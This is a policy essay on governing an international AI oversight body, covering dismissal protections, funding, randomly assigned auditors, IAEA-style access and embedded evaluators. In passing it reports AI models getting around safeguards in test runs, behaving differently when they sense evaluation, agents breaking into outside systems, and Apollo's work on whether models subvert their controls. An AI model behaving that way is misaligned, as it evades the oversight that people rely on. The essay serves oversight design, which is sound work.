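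The members of that committee should not come from the panel. Oweke notes that the resolution left the panel to set its own procedures, including its conflict-of-interest rules, whereas a plenary of member states decides these at the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart. If governments wrote the rules, they could use them to exclude scientists they found inconvenient. But the co-chairs and vice-chairs of the UN Panel must write and apply rules that cover themselves. A few retired judges or research-integrity officers with no role in AI could make these decisions more easily.

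### Removing the head of an organisation

A government that dislikes a panel's findings would have to pressure many people. The head of an organisation is a much easier target, because one person assigns inspectors, hires staff and signs reports.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and stockpiles. In 2000 its member states unanimously gave him a second term, to run until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, accusing him of mismanagement and ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could then have gone into Iraq, which would have made it harder to argue for war.

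Bustani refused to resign, and in March 2002 a motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council. The United States then called a special conference of all member states. On 22 April they voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the 98 states that took part had voted for it.

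Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by member states. In Judgment 2232, of July 2003, the tribunal rejected this argument and set the dismissal aside. It held that letting states dismiss the head of an organisation at will would expose international officials to pressure and political change. States could still remove a Director-General for grave misconduct in exceptional cases, but only after the accused had presented a defence to an independent and impartial body.

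The tribunal awarded Bustani the pay he would have earned until May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had been in office for about a year. The organisation had to pay, not the governments that had led the campaign to remove him. The ruling established an important principle, but a payment of that size would probably not deter a government that badly wants to remove someone.

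An AI body needs to protect its head before states vote on dismissal. The founding text could list the grounds for dismissal, such as corruption or incapacity, and require written charges. A panel of judges from outside the organisation would hear the head's defence within, say, 60 days. States could vote only if the judges upheld a charge, and dismissal would need two-thirds of all the states present, including those that abstained. In Bustani's case that would have been 66 votes, 18 more than his opponents had. States could still remove a corrupt or incapable head, as they need to, but could not dismiss one for a vague "lack of confidence" after an unwelcome finding.

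Governments can also wait until an official's term ends and back someone else. Robert Watson, an outspoken atmospheric scientist, lost his bid for re-election as chair of the IPCC within a week of Bustani's dismissal. The Bush administration had backed the winner, Rajendra Pachauri. A year earlier, the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. Many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world, so American opposition may not have decided the result. Still, rules against dismissal don't stop a chair who wants a second term from having a reason to avoid annoying large members.

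A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason. But even a good head would have to leave, and every head would then need another job, quite possibly in an industry that pays far more than an international organisation. The contract should therefore bar the head from working for a developer for two years after leaving, and continue to pay part of their salary during that time. The same rule could apply to senior evaluators for a shorter period. This would make recruitment harder, since few engineers will readily give up the best-paid jobs in their field, so the body would have to offer better salaries or accept less experienced staff.

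## Paying for the body

Good evaluators are expensive, and a government or company that pays for them can threaten to stop paying. Founders can't remove that risk, but they can decide how many payers the body depends on, what conditions a payer may attach to its money, and how long the body could keep working without its largest payer.

### What each payer can threaten

An oversight body could draw on five kinds of money:

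- Assessed dues are what members owe under a fixed formula, usually based on the size of their economies. A member cannot tie its dues to a project, but it can pay late, vote for a smaller budget or leave.
- Voluntary gifts from governments come on the giver's terms. A donor can earmark money for work it likes and let other work run short without ever criticising it.
- Foundations can earmark money too, and some may hold shares in the companies that the body examines.
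- Fees are payments for a service, such as testing a model. If developers can choose another tester, a strict body will lose customers.
- A levy is a charge that the law imposes on every developer, for example in proportion to its computing power. Developers cannot avoid it by finding a gentler examiner, but they can lobby governments to reduce it, and an international body would need its member states to collect it.

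Fees threaten an oversight body's independence less when the companies paying them cannot avoid the body. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from drug companies' fees, but for many new medicines those companies have no other route to the EU market. A body that tested AI models only at developers' request would lack this protection, because developers could stop using it and so stop paying.

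A body can also fund different tasks from different sources. The IAEA pays for most of its inspections from dues and for much of its technical help to members from voluntary contributions. This division would suit AI oversight, because a donor who stopped paying for training courses would do less damage than one who stopped paying for evaluations.

### The World Health Organization

The WHO relies mainly on donations, which limits its control over its spending. In 2020–21, members' dues made up only 16% of its budget (WHO, 2025). More than 85% of its voluntary funding is tightly earmarked (Leclerc, *World Health Organization at a crossroads*, 2026). Donors' priorities, such as health security, can therefore crowd out other needs, and during the COVID-19 pandemic the WHO struggled to move money where it was needed. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he wanted a WHO that was no longer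 "a contractor to the biggest donors" (*WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

In 2022, WHO member states agreed to raise dues gradually to 50% of its core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They have since approved two increases of 20% each. China opposed the second, asking for more time and for alternatives with smaller increases. Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* reports that China later promised the WHO an additional $500 million by 2030. Some of that money may be dues, but a government can have good reason to prefer gifts, since it can decide each year whether to repeat them.

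Leclerc puts the share of dues at around 40% after the two increases, which is hard to reconcile with the amounts members owe. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* projected dues of $537 million for 2026 without the United States. If members owe the same in 2027, dues will cover about a quarter of the core budget for those two years, and about 17% of the whole budget, which includes polio and emergencies. Dues covered 16% of the whole budget in 2020–21, the low share that prompted the reform. The US departure has therefore cancelled nearly all the progress on this measure.

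President Trump gave notice of the American withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In his executive order, he complained that China contributed nearly 90% less than the United States. That was about right for total contributions in 2022–23, when China gave $0.16 billion and the United States $1.28 billion. But most of the gap came from voluntary American contributions. Their shares of dues were much closer, at about 15% for China and 22% for the United States.

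Leclerc estimates that the United States' withdrawal left the WHO $1.3 billion short, or 18% of its previous budget. Members adopted a budget of $6.2 billion for 2026–27, 9% less than in the previous two years. Swissinfo reports that the organisation expected its staff to fall from 9,401 in January 2025 to 7,360 by June 2026. Other governments were also cutting health aid, so the United States was not responsible for the whole decline.

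Earmarking concentrated the damage in particular programmes. The United States supplied less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, but about half the money for tuberculosis programmes and 75% of the money for programmes on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. A funder of AI oversight could likewise provide a modest share of a body's total budget but nearly all its money for testing models.

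The rules on leaving did not protect the WHO's income. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for that year. It gave the notice, but Free Malaysia Today reports that it did not pay about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that member states suspended its voting rights for the 2027 assembly, a weak penalty for a government that had already stayed away from the 2026 one. An AI body could collect dues a year in advance, so that a member that left would already have paid for its notice period.

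Draft calculations by the WHO used a "78% model", which appears to leave the missing American dues, 22% of the total, uncollected rather than divide them among the remaining members. For their dues to cover half of today's core budget, those members would have to pay roughly twice as much. The Gates Foundation has become the WHO's largest funder. It may be a more reliable donor than many governments, but its priorities now matter more, and no country's voters can change them.

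Dues would not have solved all of the WHO's problems with powerful members. Critics accused it of deferring to China early in the COVID-19 pandemic, although China supplied only 2% of its budget in 2022–23. The WHO depended on Chinese officials for information about the outbreak, and would have done so however it was funded.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI oversight body spends $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month. In one case, a single donor gives $40 million. In another, the whole budget comes from dues, and no member may pay more than 22% of it, the share the United States paid at the WHO. The table shows how much the body loses if its largest payer leaves, and how long a reserve would cover the loss.

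| Payer that leaves | Operation lost each year | A reserve of $22 million lasts | A reserve of $40 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor giving $40 million | 4.8 months | 6.6 months | 12 months |
| Member paying $22 million | 2.6 months | 12 months | About 22 months |

A reserve of $22 million would give the body with capped dues a full year to find new money or shrink in an orderly way. The body with the large donor would need $40 million for the same protection. If each saved $5 million a year, the first would take a little over four years to build its reserve and the second would take eight. A new body would therefore be most exposed in its early years, when it is also least established, so founders should ask members to pay for the reserve when they join.

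The reserve is useful even if nobody leaves. A government that threatens to withdraw over an unwelcome finding has much less influence if everyone knows that the body can publish it and keep working for a year. However, two large members might object to the same finding and leave together. If both paid the maximum, the body would lose $44 million a year, enough to fund 5.3 months of operation, and a reserve of $22 million would cover the loss for only six months.

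Earmarking makes the donor's departure more damaging than the table shows. If testing models costs $50 million and all $40 million from the donor is for testing, then testing loses 80% of its budget when the donor leaves, and other programmes lose nothing. The reserve would help only if the head of the body could spend it on any programme.

A cap on dues also does little if members can make unlimited voluntary contributions. The United States gave the WHO an average of $237 million a year in voluntary contributions between 2012 and 2024, well above its 2025 dues of about $135 million. An AI body should apply the cap to everything a government gives, including staff, computing power and office space. It would then have to refuse some money, which is hard for any organisation and especially for one that needs expensive computing. But if the donor in the example could give only $22 million,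 the body would have to find the other $18 million elsewhere before it came to depend on that money.

### The UN Panel's donors

The UN Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's preliminary report did not disclose how much each donor gave, how much was money rather than help in kind, or what conditions were attached. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

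These details matter more than the donors' names. A donor who covers 5% of the panel's costs without conditions has little influence, while one who pays for the staff who work on a particular brief could have a lot. Readers can't tell which of these describes any of the four donors. The same details would help readers judge the allegation made in September that the panel's donors have close ties to companies it has assessed.

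Tucker and colleagues propose that donors pay into a common or ring-fenced fund, so that no government's money supports a specific piece of work. They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. The UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. That is an important protection, but staff who schedule meetings and prepare background papers can still influence what members have time to consider.

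Pooling would stop a donor from steering money towards a favourite topic, but the donor could still leave, and a fund with four contributors could easily lose a third of its money at once. The panel would therefore also need more donors or multi-year pledges. A fully separate secretariat would need its own accountants, lawyers and recruiters, which might be too expensive for a panel of 40 unpaid experts. It would be cheaper for the co-chairs to choose the scientific staff and decide on their contracts while the UN continued to run the payroll.

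### When companies pay their own auditors

A company that chooses and pays its auditor has far more influence than a donor that contributes to a common budget. Gujarat, a state in western India, has required yearly pollution audits of many factories since 1996. The factories hired the auditors, who measured pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

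These safeguards had little effect. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

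1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so that the average stayed the same.

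Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

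The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen them. This is probably the most useful result for designing an oversight body, because it suggests that the same auditors will report more honestly under better rules.

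About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings.

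Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also expect that some of the changes would fail on their own. For example, if auditors were paid centrally but factories could still choose them, factories would look for lenient ones.

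There are several reasons to be careful about applying the results to AI:

- Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and some may have worked for its developer or a rival.
- A pollution limit is a number, and two competent teams can measure the same chimney. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.
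- The regulator could punish factories. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of them, so an accurate report could cost a factory a great deal.
- The factories were small or medium-sized. A leading AI company could offer an auditor a future contract or job worth far more than any accuracy bonus.

None of this makes it safer to let AI companies choose their auditors. If anything, the last reason suggests that the conflict of interest could be worse than in Gujarat.

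### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and has four layers. Each company will:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and make sure that they do not break into other systems
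2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the external auditor. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* call the auditor "independent" but don't specify who does either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company will most likely choose and pay its own auditor unless the companies agree otherwise. The companies also plan to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may write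 the standards that their auditors apply.

This closely resembles the old system in Gujarat, except that the auditors there at least reported to a regulator. Under the accord, an honest and alarming report would go to a committee of the company's own directors. They might act on it, but a hospital using the model might not hear about it.

The accord's supporters can fairly reply that AI companies have more reason than a textile factory to want accurate audits. A factory's neighbours suffer most of the harm from its pollution, whereas a developer whose model breaks into other companies' systems may lose customers and face lawsuits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a significant step that every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of audits. The accord also acknowledges that governments may later turn its steps into law. But a company may want to know its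 weaknesses and still not want its auditor to write them down in the month before a major release.

The accord could borrow most of the Gujarat system without new technology. The six companies would pay into a common fund, under a formula based on revenue or computing power. An office outside the industry would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random and pay them a fixed fee. A company could reject one or two auditors, such as one that also works for a rival, but could not choose its own. The same rules could cover evaluators who work inside a developer. National governments could run the office, or an international body could if Washington agreed.

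Repeat checks would need some adjustment because there are so few companies. If each auditor did one large audit a year and a second team repeated 20% of all audits, an auditor would have a 20% chance of being checked that year. If the office instead divided each audit into ten tests and repeated each test with a 20% probability, the chance of at least one check would rise to 89%. An international body could start with these repeat tests, which need fewer staff than full audits but would still require access to the models.

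Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. When two teams can honestly disagree, a bonus for matching the second team's result would reward auditors for guessing what that team will find. The office should therefore limit bonuses to tests that competent teams can reproduce, such as checking whether a model escapes a specified test environment within a fixed number of attempts. For questions of judgement, it could pay both teams the same fee and ask them to explain any disagreement in writing.

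## Securing access to models, laboratories and incident records

Assigning auditors at random and paying them a flat fee makes it hard for a company to buy a good report, but the company can still decide what the auditor sees. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 test runs, and in 20 of them a model got around its safeguards. If the developer picks 100 runs to hand over, it can leave out all 20, and even an honest, skilled auditor will find nothing wrong. If the auditor picks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 88%.

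Letting an auditor choose runs at random helps only if the developer's list of runs is complete, because the auditor can't select bad runs that the developer has left off. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Completeness is much harder to check, as the IAEA discovered in Iraq in 1991.

### How nuclear safeguards work

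Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The agency calls these checks safeguards. They have five parts:

1. In its declaration, the state lists all its nuclear material and describes the design of every facility that handles it.
2. Operators account for the material by recording what arrives, what leaves and what remains. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If staff measure only 109 kg, the agency has to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.
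3. On routine inspections, inspectors visit agreed points in the declared facilities, compare the records with what they count and measure, and check the seals and cameras they left behind.
4. If the agency thinks that a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection of other places. It needs the state's agreement, though the Board can demand access that it considers essential and urgent.
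5. States can also sign an Additional Protocol. They then have to report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples of dust that may contain traces of undeclared work.

The first three parts mainly test whether a declaration is correct. The other two help inspectors to find what it leaves out.

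### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material where Iraq said it was. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to let inspectors go anywhere. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that routine inspections had not covered. Satellite images and a defector's account helped them decide where to look. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph lorries carrying equipment away.

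The earlier inspectors' rules allowed them to check only whether Iraq had diverted declared material, so bias or incompetence does not explain this failure. Other governments took the inspectors' clean findings as reassurance about Iraq's whole nuclear programme. An AI evaluator could mislead people in the same way by truthfully reporting that the three models a company submitted were safe, if the company was also using a fourth that it had not submitted.

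In 1992 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections and use outside information, such as other governments' intelligence. It also asked states to report new facilities as soon as they decided to build them. A year later, samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency did not get in, but the refusal gave other governments reason to think that something was probably wrong, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. States can choose whether to adopt a protocol, and more than 140 have brought one into force.

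### Iran and the limits of consent

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2016, after a deal with six world powers that limited its nuclear programme, but stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its basic safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In early July, an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left.

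Some inspectors returned that summer to unbombed sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed ones. A September agreement to resume inspections soon collapsed. The agency estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify this stockpile for five months.

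Iran's basic safeguards agreement stayed in force throughout, so Iran was still legally required to admit inspectors. It kept them out anyway, and the agency had no means of its own to force entry. Iran argued that the Board's finding had given its enemies a pretext for the attack. Whether or not that was true, a state that thinks inspections help its enemies will be tempted to end them. Governments might have the same worry about letting foreigners examine a model that their own intelligence services use.

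### A power that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors a stronger right of access than the nuclear treaty does. Any member can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request.

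The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. Once the team arrives, the state has up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. The convention protects unrelated secrets through "managed access", under which the state can cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. The state must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

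No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and for the next eleven years inspectors reported gaps in its declaration. After its government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 places might have been involved in chemical weapons work, beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Governments had several reasons not to request a challenge inspection, in Syria or elsewhere. They might have to reveal intelligence, the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused state could retaliate with a challenge of its own.

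The right to request a challenge inspection may deter some cheating even if no government uses it, but nobody can tell how much. A government that requests one is accusing another state of breaking a treaty. An AI body could make inspections less politically contentious by having its own staff choose some short-notice visits at random each year, since these would involve no accusation. Governments could keep the right to request others.

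### Why AI is harder to inspect

Nuclear accounting relies on removed material being missing from the inventory. Copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, so the developer's inventory looks the same after a theft as before. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter and would fit on a portable drive.

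Inspectors of AI models also have no fixed threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb. A model's danger depends on its abilities, its safeguards and the tools that people connect to it, and a developer can change any of these quickly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour, so a model, unlike a uranium sample, may behave differently when inspectors test it.

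Specialised chips are easier to count than models. If a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, 100,000 chips would finish it in about 29 days. Inspectors who knew how many chips a company had and how it used them could notice an undeclared run of that size. But 10,000 chips could do the same work in under ten months, and the chips that train models can also run them for customers. Counting chips may help inspectors check whether a list of large models is complete, but they would learn little from it about what those models can do.

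The nuclear comparison also has a political weakness. The IAEA applies full safeguards to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI body would have to start with the most powerful states, because the frontier developers are there.

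Software makes it easier to check whether the model a developer releases is the one evaluators tested. Evaluators can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, for the model they test and compare it with the hash of the released model. If the two match, the developer has not substituted another model, although it may still have changed the filters or tools around it.

### Britain loses and regains early access

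AISI, Britain's testing institute, relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. For a while, it worked closely with its American counterpart under these arrangements. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

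On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

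Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

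On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to Reuters' account of that report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

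According to LBC, The Telegraph attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to a request from the US government. This is plausible, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations. It is also unclear how consistently the government applied its policy. AISI tested Astra in advance, but that may be because American agencies had finished with it first.

The US government had a reasonable security concern, because a model that can break into computers could harm American systems before anyone has repaired them. A head start of, say, two weeks would address much of that concern. An open-ended request lets the host government decide whether foreign evaluators ever see a model before release. AISI's expert staff and large budget did not help it test Mythos 5.1.

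### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and see much of what its employees see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Accenture also seems a poor fit for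 Anthropic's own criteria. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, these call for independence from the developer, such as owning no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is stronger. Days before the announcement on 15 October, Reuters reported that both developers wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

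Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. However, a bank cannot choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

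OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of models. The terms vary:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
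- Transluce has six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
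- Goodfire will monitor training and help to debug models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so this is closer to consultancy than to oversight.

Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has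 sued OpenAI.)

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced the company to accept credible outsiders. That seems fair, since the pilots could still produce important findings, and evaluators who publish what they could not see are far more useful than those who do not disclose it. But a government should not treat a good report from a six-week pilot as equivalent to the result of a full inspection.

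Time also seriously limits investigations. When METR and another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into outside systems in July, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

### What an access agreement must settle

An international body would need the same access from every developer, so it should write a standard agreement before it negotiates with any of them. The agreement has to settle six questions.

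The developer should list every model above an agreed level of computing or capability, including those it uses only internally. The oversight body should be able to compare this list with records of chip use and choose which models to test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment in early 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This shows that developers can provide such access when they want to.

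Testing just before release is too late if a model has already caused harm inside the company or escaped during training. Evaluators should be able to start testing when a developer first makes substantial internal use of a model, and to return after major changes. The agreement could give the home government a head start that ends on a fixed date.

Besides being able to query a model, evaluators need to see its raw reasoning, test a version without some of the safeguards, read test records and talk privately with staff. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Documents that staff wrote before they knew an outsider would read them are probably the most useful of these sources, because nobody could have adapted them to the review.

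Both the developer and its home government can block access, so both should sign the access agreement. If either refuses a request, a named official should give the reasons in writing within a few days. Without a deadline, a company could avoid refusing by delaying its answer until after the model's release. The oversight body should be free to publish that it was refused access.

The body can protect secrets better by testing models on the developer's premises and equipment than by having copies sent abroad. Outside evaluators still add some risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Governments will also worry about spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence. Managed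 access, which lets a company hide sensitive items during an inspection, would help, provided that evaluators could record what the company hid.

An international oversight body should at least be free to publish its conclusions, the access it asked for and received, and how any redactions affected its confidence. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full report. The body could accept a delay in publishing such results, but a permanent ban would hide findings about the models that outsiders know least about.

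Developers can reasonably object that all this would be expensive and distracting, especially if several governments wanted the same thing. One international team could replace some of those visits. But governments would have to trust its results enough to give up their own visits, and after the AISI episode few are likely to do so quickly.

### Getting incident records that are complete

Evaluators see a model for a few weeks, and incidents show how it behaves outside that period. Governments increasingly require developers to report incidents, but the deadlines differ. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies that sign it two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's law on frontier AI allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New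 York's will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. The Straits Times reported that Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents.

An international body could ask national regulators for a copy of every report they receive under these rules. That would be cheaper than setting up a new reporting system, and the proposed international register could use the same reports. But each regulator would pass on only what its own law covers, so the body would need a common form that records what happened, which model was involved, when the developer found out and which outside systems the model reached.

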